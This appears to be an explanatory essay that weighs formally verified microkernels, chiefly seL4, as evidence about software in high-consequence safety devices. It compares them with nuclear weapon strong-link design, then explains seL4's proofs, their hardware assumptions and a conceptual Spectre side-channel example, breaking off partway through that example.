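# Formally verified microkernels as evidence that small software can carry strong safety claims

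## What do nuclear safety engineers ask of a safety device, and why have they kept software out?

A microkernel is the core of an operating system reduced to the few functions that must run with full hardware privilege. Everything else, such as file systems and network code, runs as ordinary programs on top of it. Because a microkernel is so small, it is a natural candidate for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case. The specification is a precise description, in logic, of what the program must and must not do. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that accepts a step only if the rules of its logic allow it.

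seL4, the best-known formally verified microkernel, has about 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that it does only what its specification allows. Its admirers cite it as evidence that small software can carry a very strong safety claim. The engineers who keep nuclear weapons from going off by accident are among the people with the most reason to doubt this. For decades they have relied on mechanical switches and avoided software because they believe nobody can rid software of defects. Whether a verified microkernel refutes them depends on exactly what they are claiming.

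### The Walske limits

American weapon designers must meet two demands, known together as "always/never". The weapon must always work when the president authorises its use, and must never work otherwise. These demands conflict, because every switch that blocks an accidental detonation could also block an intended one. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* distinguishes safety, which concerns how things fail, from reliability, which concerns what must work.

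Until 1968 nobody had settled what "never" meant in numbers. Some agencies assumed that an accident had happened and asked how likely a nuclear yield then was. Others folded the chance of the accident into the figure. According to Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, it was not even clear whether a stated probability covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, then assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, fixed the wording. Before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

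- one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per weapon lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million (10⁻⁶) per accident or exposure, in abnormal environments.

An abnormal environment is a condition outside normal operation, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike, in which the weapon need not work but must stay safe. The one-in-a-million limit assumes that the aircraft has already crashed and is burning, so a designer can't count the rarity of crashes toward meeting it. Both figures still apply. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved that August, repeats them and favors passive safety features over active ones. An active feature, like a car's air bag, has to act to provide protection, while a passive one is already in its safe state.

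Nobody can confirm numbers like these by experiment. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give 50% confidence that one safety subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand times, and only for one subset of conditions. (A device that fails once in a thousand trials has an even chance of getting through 693 of them, because 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5.) Many of these tests would destroy the hardware. So engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, describe the limits as "asserted" rather than demonstrated, based on first principles of physics and chemistry, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The safety claim for a mechanical device is therefore also an argument, which matters when comparing it with software.

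### How a strong link stays safe when broken

Earlier weapons depended on electrical switches that an accident could operate. Many of these "ready/safe" switches ran off a small motor that needed a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, but in a crash a loose wire could also supply 28 volts. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, leaving only a low-voltage switch. Later in the decade, Sandia's engineers began studying how components behaved in fires and impacts, and Weaver reports that the results shocked them. Circuit boards melted and formed new short circuits, and a blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed.

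Nuclear safety engineers came to rely on the strong link, a mechanical switch set into a barrier around the parts that a detonation requires. It blocks arming energy unless it receives a specific "unique signal", a pattern of long and short pulses chosen because nothing in storage, flight or an accident is likely to reproduce it. The pattern that conveys human intent is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to supply it. The switch locks permanently in the safe position if it receives a wrong pattern, and it is designed to stay in that position if damage breaks it. Because no switch survives every fire, the weapon also contains a weak link, a component that it needs in order to detonate. The weak link is made with a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong link or the barrier gives way, so the weapon stops working before the strong link can fail.

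This is persuasive because the designer needs to know little about the accident. The designer has to get the order of two failures right, and a melting point does not depend on how the aircraft crashed. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explicitly requires that engineers be able to show safety without precisely defining the accident scenarios. A single strong link does not have to reach one in a million alone, because designers split that limit among independent subsystems and require one in a thousand from each.

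*Stronglinks*, a 2013 article in Sandia Lab News, the laboratory's newspaper, says that strong links use mechanical parts because these are highly predictable in an accident. The electrical strong link for the W76-1 warhead has 180 unique parts and 250 separate pieces, which workers assemble by hand, sometimes with tweezers under a microscope, but it behaves simply when crushed or burned. Brewer writes that predictability requires engineers to be able to identify the critical parameters of a safety feature, analyse them, test them physically, reproduce them in manufacture, and verify that the finished parts have them.

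### The case against software

In *Safety Threats from Electronic Products*, a set of Sandia slides for a workshop on nuclear explosive safety, Huffman (2019) objects that "software will fail" and that its defects cannot be eliminated because of its size and complexity. Huffman supports this mostly with a long series of accidents.

The most telling of them is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that injured or killed six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its makers had removed the hardware interlocks of earlier models and relied on software instead. One defect involved a variable that the program increased during setup. Every 256th increase reset it to zero, and the machine could then deliver its full beam with nothing to weaken it. The older Therac-20 had the same defects, but its hardware safety devices prevented overdoses. For a weapon engineer, the comparison is close to a controlled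 experiment because the machines shared the same faults and only the Therac-20 had those devices.

Two of Huffman's other cases show that software can fail even when it is better made than the Therac-25's or has a backup computer. The software behind AT&T's nine-hour telephone failure in 1990 was highly tested and full of fault-tolerant features, but the code that handled errors contained a fault. When a number too large for its variable crashed a computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, control passed to a backup that ran the same software and had already crashed.

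Still, nobody had proved any of these programs correct, and the Therac-25 did not even have a requirements specification. The list is good evidence about software as industry normally writes it, including software that industry tests hard, but weak evidence about a small program with a machine-checked proof. Huffman lists "formal analysis" among the techniques for keeping a fault from becoming a failure, but the slides under that heading contain a development process and a table of criticality levels, and no proof. Huffman's argument that size and complexity make defects ineradicable is also weaker for smaller programs.

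*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) credits the absence of accidental detonations to very conservative engineering and simple mechanical systems. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, was writing about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The essay recommends minimising software wherever hardware can give more assurance, and it rules out AI altogether on the grounds that nobody can make it trustworthy now or in the foreseeable future.

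Yet Leveson thinks good software is possible. She attributes the extraordinarily low rate of in-flight errors in the Space Shuttle's on-board software to careful requirements, slow and disciplined development, and NASA's close control. She also concedes that engineers will not be able to keep software out of critical functions in future.

Leveson argues that a system can be unsafe even when every component in it is perfectly reliable. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs deployed and produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, because its developers had been told that was what they would mean, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed, although the legs and the software had both met their requirements. The essay adds that engineers can calculate failure probabilities only for events that behave randomly, and that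 software does not. If so, it is unclear what a limit such as one in a million would mean for a program.

### The case for proof

*When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (Epifanovskaya, 2022) gives two reasons why weapons are still acquiring software. Aircraft such as the B-2 and the new B-21 exchange commands with their weapons through digital interfaces. A processor in the weapon also lets engineers fix a problem by changing a few lines of code, whereas making a new custom chip might take months.

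Epifanovskaya, a former systems engineer in the weapons complex, agrees with the sceptics that testing cannot bring software within the Walske limits. A program with four variables, each of which can take 2³² values, has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of inputs. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 10²⁸ years. Ordinary testing is also poorly suited to a "never" requirement, because it checks that the program does what it should, and it is much harder to check that the program will not do what it shouldn't. Unlike Huffman, Epifanovskaya concludes that designers should write weapon software from the start in a form they can analyse mathematically, and then prove that it cannot reach a forbidden state.

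A group at Sandia had been saying much the same for years. Testing cannot ensure the absence of failure and formal methods can, according to Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a poster from 2016. Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, describe how the group does it for the software inside weapon components:

1. An analyst reads the system specification, a Word document, and translates it by hand into a state machine, a diagram of the states a controller can be in and the events that move it between them.
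2. The analyst does the same for the more detailed specification of the individual device.
3. Tools prove that the device's state machine is a refinement of the system's, meaning that every behaviour of the detailed description is one that the abstract description allows.
4. Further tools prove that the C code matches the device's state machine.
5. CompCert, a compiler that comes with its own correctness proof, turns the C code into the binary that runs.

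If the chain holds and analysts prove that the controller never does something in the abstract description, where such proofs are easiest, then the binary never does it either. No proof covers the first step of the chain, in which a person reads English.

The group also disputes Huffman's premise. In *Dishwashers of Armageddon*, slides from October 2019, Armstrong, Evans and colleagues (2019) observe that weapon controls are mostly about as complicated as a dishwasher. The controls must meet many strict requirements, but their logic is small, which makes them close to ideal for proof. Huffman's slides come from the same laboratory and year, and the two sets can be reconciled because Huffman describes software in general, while Armstrong's group describes controllers designed with a proof in mind. Such design is necessary because, as Mayo points out in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical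 World*, theorems of Alan Turing and Henry Rice imply that no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. Morris Wright and colleagues therefore warn that applying an arbitrary verification technique to an arbitrary design is doomed to fail.

Wick (2020), in *Formal Methods for NC3*, calls the use of proof critical for the systems that Leveson wants to keep simple. Wick works for Galois, a company that builds verification tools, and so has a stake in the answer, but acknowledges that a proof guarantees a set of properties only under a set of assumptions, for instance that the mathematical model of the hardware is right and that nobody has tampered with the software. Wick wants engineers to test those assumptions separately, and says that full verification of a complex system was still some way off in 2020. The weapons laboratories do not regard the matter as settled either. Sandia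 National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign* (2024) describes a seven-year, $45 million research programme set up because engineers cannot evaluate digital technologies the way they evaluate analog ones.

### What exactly is the claim?

People who say that a safety device should not contain software may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

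They may mean that software always contains defects, a claim that a single useful program without any would refute. Leveson says that the stories of "zero-defects" Shuttle code are untrue, but CompCert is a better candidate. Armstrong's group notes that researchers who fed random test programs to C compilers found hundreds of errors in the mainstream ones and none in CompCert's core. This doesn't prove that the core has no defects. The evidence to look for is a long and hostile search of a proved program, with a record of whether each bug lay inside or outside what the proof covered.

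Or they may mean that nobody can show software to be free of defects. Even a program that happened to have none would be useless as a safety device, because no engineer could honestly sign for it. Epifanovskaya's arithmetic supports the claim that testing cannot show this. A machine-checked proof such as seL4's is the obvious counterexample, though its strength depends on its trusted base, which is everything the proof does not establish but that must be right for its conclusion to hold for the real system. The sceptics would have a stronger case if investigators traced a serious failure to the trusted base of a proved program. Demanding certainty does not help their case, because the strong link does not meet that standard either. Its one-in-a-thousand figure is an assertion from physics, backed by some tests.

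Software free of defects may still fail differently from a mechanism, and no proof about source code can settle whether it does. A strong link's safe state is a position of metal parts, while a program's is a pattern of voltages in a chip, and Sandia's engineers learned in the 1960s what fire does to circuit boards. The relevant evidence would come from damaged hardware, and Sandia has begun research on how digital logic behaves in accidents. The Mars Polar Lander is also relevant, because its software did exactly what its requirements specified. A strong link could also have a bad requirement, but its requirement is to stay shut unless one particular pattern arrives, which is simple enough for a reviewer to hold in mind all at once.

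## What has been proved about the seL4 microkernel?

An operating-system kernel runs many programs on one processor, shares out the memory, and stops each program from interfering with the others. The processor lets the kernel do anything, so one bad pointer in the kernel can corrupt every program on the machine. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales therefore chose to prove a kernel correct. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does only what its specification allows, a property called functional correctness. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the group finished the proof on 29 July 2009 by removing the last "sorry", the word that marks a theorem assumed but not yet proved.

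### What the kernel does

seL4 gives programs four basic things:

- threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor;
- address spaces, each of which fixes the memory that a program can see;
- message passing, through which programs ask one another for services;
- capabilities, which control access to everything else.

A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a thread or a block of memory, and specifies its holder's rights over it. The kernel keeps these tokens in its own memory, so a program can use the ones it has but can't forge new ones. Five of seL4's six system calls require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor. A program that reads a sensor might hold only a capability for sending messages to the sensor's driver, in which case it couldn't access the network card.

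seL4 also controls memory through capabilities. When the system starts, the kernel gives the first user program capabilities to all free memory, in blocks called "untyped" memory. To create a thread, a program must provide some of its untyped memory, which the kernel "retypes" into a thread object. The kernel never allocates from a shared pool, so a program that uses too much memory can exhaust only its own supply.

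Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the designers followed a strict rule of leaving out of the kernel anything an ordinary program could do, so even device drivers run outside it. The kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, adds that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, so leaving out a feature reduces the work by more than that feature's share of the specification. Although the kernel is small, its functions depend heavily on one another, so the team could not easily divide it into modules and prove them one at a time.

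The designers also wrote the code to make the proof easier. Most kernel calls have a checking phase, which changes nothing, and an execution phase, which cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. Its programmers avoided some features of C, such as calls through function pointers. seL4 was still fast. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message on an optimised path through the C code, against 206 for hand-written assembly in a comparable kernel. They had not verified this "fast path" in 2009, but did so later.

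### Refinement

The original proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of logic, describes what each operation does. The executable specification, about 13,000 lines that the group generated automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code itself, which was 8,700 lines long in 2009.

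The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how each more detailed description of seL4 makes choices that the previous one left open. In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

Showing that a concrete description C refines an abstract one A means matching every behaviour of C with a behaviour of A. Since a kernel can run forever, nobody can compare whole behaviours one by one. The group instead used forward simulation, which reduces the problem to single steps. It requires a relation R that pairs each state s of the concrete system with the abstract states σ that it can represent. For every s, σ and s′, one then proves:

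(s, σ) ∈ R and s →C s′  ⟹  there is a σ′ such that σ →A σ′ and (s′, σ′) ∈ R.

If the two systems are in matching states and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step that leaves them matching again. Anything the user can see must be the same in both systems. If the initial states match, repeating the argument gives a matching abstract run for every concrete run, however long.

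Consider a toy allocator that hands out eight pages of memory, numbered 0 to 7. The abstract state is the set F of free pages. To allocate a page, the abstract system picks any p in F, returns it and replaces F with F \ {p}, which is F without p. If F is empty, it returns an error. The implementation has an array b of eight bits, in which b[i] = 1 means that page i is free. It scans upward from b[0], stops at the first 1, sets that bit to 0 and returns its position. If there is no 1, it returns an error. The relation R is

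F = {i : b[i] = 1}.

Suppose b is 00101100, so F = {2, 4, 5}. The implementation returns 2 and leaves b′ = 00001100. The specification also allows 4 or 5, but simulation needs only one matching choice. Picking 2 leaves F′ = {4, 5}, the positions of the 1s in b′, so R holds again.

The general proof is only slightly longer. Let i be the first position with b[i] = 1. By R, page i is in F, so the specification allows the implementation to return it. Clearing b[i] removes i from the positions of the 1s and changes nothing else, so {j : b′[j] = 1} = F \ {i}. If b has no 1s, then F is empty, and the specification and the implementation both return an error. A tester could try all 256 arrays for eight pages, but this proof also works for a million pages. If the programmer forgot to clear the bit, the kernel could give the same page to two programs. The proof would then fail, because b′ would equal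 b and the positions of its 1s would still be F instead of F \ {i}.

Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's C code refines an executable specification, and that this specification refines an abstract one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In the proof, a user program may change any memory it can access, in any way, and make any request of the kernel, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

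### Invariants

An invariant is a property that holds in every state the system can reach. The toy allocator needed none, but most real optimisations do. Suppose a programmer adds a counter n of free pages, so that the allocator can report an error without scanning. The allocator now checks that n > 0 and then scans for a 1 without watching for the end of the array. This is safe only if

n = the number of positions i with b[i] = 1.

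If n is 1 when every bit is 0, the scan runs off the end of the array. So the proof has to show that every operation keeps n equal to the number of 1 bits, including operations that don't allocate. For instance, a function that frees a page must not add one to n if the page was already free.

seL4 has the same problem on a larger scale. Its scheduling queues duplicate information that is already stored with each thread, and the group had to prove that the two copies always agree. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which they sort into four kinds:

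- low-level memory invariants, for instance that no two kernel objects overlap;
- typing invariants, for instance that a reference to a thread leads to a thread and not to garbage;
- data-structure invariants, for instance that the backward links in a list lead to the right items;
- algorithmic invariants, which are specific to how seL4 works and took the most effort.

Deleting an object shows why that last kind is hard. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must ensure that nothing still refers to anything inside it. Searching all of memory would take far too long, so seL4 keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and only checks whether the block's capability has any children, which takes one quick comparison. Three invariants make this check sufficient. First, any capability to an object inside the block must be a descendant of the block's own capability, so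 if the block's capability has no children, no capabilities to those objects exist. Second, any object that contains references to other objects must have a capability somewhere, so the objects in the block contain no references. Third, whenever one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first. Nothing can therefore refer to the objects in the block, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

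Proving invariants like these took about 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification, because every operation in the kernel must preserve each invariant. After finishing this step, the group added a new kind of single-use capability for replying to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke several invariants about how capabilities are created and deleted, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort.

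### What functional correctness rules out

Testing can run every line of a program and still miss bugs. *seL4*, a shorter account of the same proof by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the example of a program fragment that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and y by x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line but miss the division by zero that occurs when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0.

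A proof of functional correctness covers all inputs, and it excludes whole classes of error along the way. If its assumptions hold, the verified C code of seL4 has:

- no buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of an array;
- no use of null pointers, which refer to nothing, or of pointers to the wrong type of data;
- no memory leaks, and no freeing of memory that is still in use;
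- no arithmetic errors, such as overflow or division by zero;
- no infinite loops within a kernel call;
- no way for an attacker to make the kernel run foreign code;
- no crash in response to a malformed request from a program.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in seL4. The proof uncovered another 144. Most had simple causes, such as typos or a misread specification, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one piece of code checked for zero instead.

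The proof covers only the kernel. A faulty driver can still hang, which will stop the programs that depend on it from working. The proof also depends on the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly being correct. In 2009 it also depended on the compiler being correct.

### From C to the binary

GCC, the compiler that turns seL4's C code into machine instructions, has hundreds of thousands of lines, and nobody has proved it correct. The group first tried replacing it with CompCert, the verified compiler that Sandia's engineers use, but the verified kernel crashed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) traces the crash to instructions for the linker, the program that joins the compiled pieces together, that relied on GCC behavior the C standard does not guarantee. The group fixed this easily. A deeper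 problem was that seL4, like most kernels, breaks the C standard by design in places, for example by turning integers into pointers, whereas CompCert's theorem appears to apply only to programs that obey the standard.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, took a different route. They let GCC do its work and then checked the result:

1. A tool reads the finished binary as a string of numbers, and a mathematical model of the Arm instruction set gives them their meaning.
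2. Another tool turns each compiled function into a formula in logic and proves as it goes that the formula is faithful to the instructions.
3. The researchers translate this formula and the C version of the same function into a common language of graphs.
4. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the binary version refines the C version. Where there are loops, the tool looks for points at which the two versions keep in step and argues by induction.

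This worked for every function in the original proof when GCC applied only light optimisation. It did not cover the assembly routines, which the original proof had also left out. With the heavier optimisation that seL4 normally uses, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014, and Klein and colleagues attributed most of the failures to routines outside the C proof. The kernel is typically 15 to 25% slower with the light setting.

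An engineer who relies on this result has to trust the checking tool and its two solvers instead of the compiler. This is an improvement because a bug in the tool matters only if it hides a real mismatch in seL4.

### The security theorems

A kernel could be functionally correct and still insecure if its specification let any program read any other's memory. The group therefore proved that the abstract specification has the security properties people expect of a kernel. By refinement, these properties also hold for the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving them on the abstract specification, rather than directly on the code, cut the effort at least tenfold.

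The theorems depend on a policy P, which labels every thread and object and lists what threads with one label may do to objects with another.

Integrity means that nothing changes without permission. If the system moves from state s to state s′ while a thread with label a is running, then for every object x:

x differs between s and s′  ⟹  P allows a to change objects with x's label.

The integrity theorem is the closest result in seL4 to a weapon designer's requirement that something must never happen. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that programs cannot get around the policy by acquiring new rights. If the capabilities in the system comply with the policy at the start, they still comply after every step.

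Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn what it has no permission to learn. The theorem compares two possible states of the system. Write s ≈ t for d if s and t look identical from inside d, a group of threads called a domain. Suppose that s ≈ t for d and also for every domain that P allows to send information to d. If s and t each take one step, to s′ and t′, then

s′ ≈ t′ for d.

The two starting states may hold different secrets in other domains, but the difference never becomes visible in domain d. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved this for the actual C code, and they believe theirs was the first such proof for a general-purpose kernel.

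Confidentiality is harder than integrity to transfer from the specification to the code. The toy allocator's specification allows it to return any free page. An implementation that returned page 2 when another program's secret is 0 and page 4 when it is 1 would be a valid refinement, but it would leak the secret. A proof of confidentiality therefore has to account for every choice the specification leaves open. The group also had to describe more precisely which memory a running program can reach, because the original proof allowed user programs to change any user memory.

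Integrity and confidentiality together amount to memory isolation, the guarantee that one program cannot read or change another's memory without permission. Availability means that one program cannot deny another the memory or processor time it is entitled to. Klein and colleagues derive availability of memory from the other two properties, since isolated programs cannot touch each other's resources. They base availability of processor time on a separate analysis of the maximum time each kernel call can take. Heiser reports that this analysis was made for Arm processors that are now mostly obsolete, that it became outdated when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, and that researchers have recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

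All of this requires the system to start in a state that complies with P. Developers can write down which program should hold which capabilities in a language called capDL. If D is such a description, correct initialisation means that

the capabilities after start-up = the capabilities listed in D.

A program that runs just after the kernel starts does this set-up, and the group proved it correct. If D complies with P, the security theorems apply from that moment on. But if a developer writes a D that gives an untrusted program access to everything, the program will have that access.

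According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the confidentiality theorem holds between domains, which run in separate time slots, but not between arbitrary threads. The theorem also doesn't cover timing, so a program may still learn something about other programs from how long its own operations take. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison (2026) still listed a proof against such leaks among the next steps.

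### Which versions have which proofs

seL4 has several proofs, each for a particular configuration, meaning a processor type and a choice of features. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. A dash means that neither the foundation nor the company that maintains the proofs reports a proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary | Initialisation |
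|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm, MCS | design only | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | August 2026 | – | begun |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | May 2021 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | June 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path | – | – | – | – |

The date for the RISC-V binary comes from *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021). Only one configuration has all the properties, and it is for a 32-bit processor, so engineers cannot yet get them all on a modern 64-bit chip.

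The two results of 2026 come from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification. In June it completed the proof of functional correctness for the mixed-criticality (MCS) configuration on RISC-V. This version of the kernel can limit how much processor time each thread uses, which matters for safety because a control program can fail by responding too late. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds. If the loop had top priority, the machine might lose network packets while it ran. With MCS, a network driver can interrupt the loop but use no more than, say, 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves the loop enough time to meet its deadline.

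The group finished the first of the two refinement steps in the MCS proof in January 2022 (Heiser 2022, *The seL4 Report*). In March 2026, Heiser still expected the second to take until 2027. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm, but has not announced security theorems for MCS on either processor.

In June, Proofcraft made the confidentiality theorem easier to use. Until then, a system that relied on confidentiality had to set each domain's share of time before the kernel was compiled and could not change it while running. A new interface lets the system switch between schedules, so domains can have long time slots while the machine starts up and shorter ones afterwards. In August, Proofcraft proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, which completed the proof of isolation for an architecture that many seL4-supported boards use.

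A small difference in hardware can put a machine outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a proof configuration for only one RISC-V board, the HiFive Unleashed. The PolarFire Icicle Kit has the same type of processor core but no proof configuration.

Multicore operation is the largest gap. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) calls seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel, but a footnote adds "only when running on a single core". The proofs treat each kernel call as an almost uninterrupted sequence of steps. When two cores run kernel code on shared data, either may change that data between any two steps of the other, so the proofs would have to show that each invariant holds under every possible interleaving. Proofcraft is working to avoid this problem by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core. In its *Development Roadmap*,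 the seL4 Foundation expects the proof for this design in the third quarter of 2028.

The verified configurations also leave out debugging interfaces, the kernel's own start-up code, and the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. Bugs turn up in unverified code, and fixing them was the main focus of the foundation's recent release 17.0.0.

### Other proved kernels

Attempts to prove a kernel correct go back to the 1970s. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, finished 90% of the specification for a secure version of Unix but only 20% of the proofs, and its simplifications for the proof slowed the kernel about tenfold. A later project called KIT completed its proof, but for 320 lines of artificial assembly code. The seL4 proof was a large step beyond these projects because it covered 8,700 lines of fast, usable C.

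CertiKOS, a kernel of about 6,500 lines from Yale University, has a proof of functional correctness for several cores running at once, which seL4 does not. Its developers published the proof in 2016, using the proof assistant Coq. So formal proof can cover more than one core, and seL4's single-core limit comes from its design and the work still outstanding.

SeKVM, which researchers at Columbia University presented in 2021, is a version of KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. KVM was not designed for verification. The researchers moved the functions that protect the virtual machines into a small core and proved that this core preserves the confidentiality and integrity of each machine's data on multicore hardware. The proof holds even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux, so they could leave the rest unverified. It does not cover availability, so an attacker could still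 stop a virtual machine from running.

Two projects from 2025 take the approach further. Atmosphere, a microkernel from the University of Utah, is written in Rust, a language whose rules exclude many memory errors. Its developers proved its functional correctness with Verus, a largely automatic tool. Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component for its cloud servers with a proof that it keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Another company, Neutrality, is building a hypervisor, Atoll, on seL4 itself, which extends the kernel's proof to cover isolation between customers on shared servers.

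Heiser argues that seL4 still has an advantage over all other verified kernels because the others use access-control lists, which record which users may use an object. An attacker who lacks access to a file can sometimes trick a more privileged program into changing it, and the list allows the change because that program has access. seL4 instead uses capabilities, which are tokens that grant access to an object. The attacker would have to send a token for the file along with the request, and has none. Heiser is hardly a neutral judge of seL4, but his point matters for safety because proving that a kernel enforces its access rules does not prevent an attack that those rules permit.

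## What do the proofs assume about the hardware?

Every theorem about seL4 concerns the kernel running on a hardware model, a mathematical description of the processor, memory and devices. If the real machine does something the model does not allow, the theorem still holds for the model but may be false of the machine. seL4's developers publish a list of the points where this could happen. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that the list is an advantage, because anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few small assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. Some of those assumptions could do a great deal of damage if they were wrong.

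### seL4's list

The seL4 proof assumes that about 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct. This code handles tasks that C cannot express, including some direct control of the hardware and saving a program's registers when it calls the kernel, then restoring them afterwards. If the code that returns to the program failed to restore one register, the program could resume with a value that another program had left there. If it failed to lower the processor's privilege, the program would resume with all the powers of the kernel.

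The proof starts only after about 1,200 lines of boot code have put the kernel into a consistent state. Errors in this code are especially serious because the proofs argue step by step from that state. The toy allocator, for example, records free pages as 1s in an array of bits. If the boot code marks a page as free when it holds part of the kernel, every later allocation still follows the specification, but one of them eventually gives that page to a program, which can overwrite it. seL4's developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to an executable specification, not down to the C code.

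A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, and copies of recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The proof assumes that the kernel clears these copies correctly and at the right moments, and that they then have no effect on its behaviour. Suppose the kernel takes a page of memory from one program and gives it to another. It deletes the page from the first program's page table, which lists the memory that program can reach. If it doesn't also clear the old translation from the TLB, the processor may keep using it, letting the first program read and change the page. The model leaves out the TLB, so in the model the two programs are still isolated.

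The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this by proving that the kernel meets certain conditions. But they listed those conditions by hand, and the machine-checked proof would not reveal a missing one. As they put it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". If they missed one, the kernel might change a translation it was relying on and then write to the wrong data.

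The proof further assumes that only the processor writes to memory. Many disk controllers and network cards also write to it, through direct memory access (DMA), and the page tables that confine programs do not confine these devices. This reduces the benefit of running drivers outside the kernel. A faulty driver could tell a network card to put the next packet at the address of the kernel's code, and the card would overwrite the kernel. Since seL4's verified configurations leave out the hardware that could confine such devices, the devices' drivers must also be verified for the kernel's theorems to hold. On some architectures, even a driver without DMA can halt the whole system by writing to a read-only device register.

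The proof also assumes that the processor works as modeled, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it stays within its operating conditions. The last assumption rules out cosmic rays flipping bits in memory.

The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the model contains every route by which information can travel. The developers say they know this is false. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity do not depend on this assumption.

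### How Spectre gets a secret past the theorem

A processor takes hundreds of cycles to fetch data from main memory, but only a few to fetch it from the nearest cache. When a program reaches a branch that depends on data still on its way from memory, a modern processor predicts from past behaviour which way the branch will go, and starts on the instructions that follow before the data arrives. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other branch.

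Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, exploits what the processor fails to discard. Imagine two programs on seL4, an attacker A and a victim V. The security policy lets A send requests to V but lets no information flow back. V has a list L of n numbers and a table T with 64 entries. To handle a request x, it runs this code:

if x < n, read T[L[x]].

The check is correct, and no request can make V read past the end of L. Somewhere past the end of L, V's memory holds a secret number between 0 and 63. Suppose it is 37. Suppose also that each address in memory has a fixed slot in the cache, and that the 64 entries of T belong in slots 0 to 63. The attack then goes as follows:

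1. A sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that x < n.
2. A reads 64 pieces of its own memory that belong in slots 0 to 63, which fills those slots with A's data. It pushes n out of the cache in the same way.
3. A sends an x chosen so that L[x] would be the location of the secret.
4. V compares x with n. While n is on its way from main memory, the processor predicts that the check will succeed and carries on. It reads the secret, 37, and then reads T[37], which goes into slot 37 and displaces A's data.
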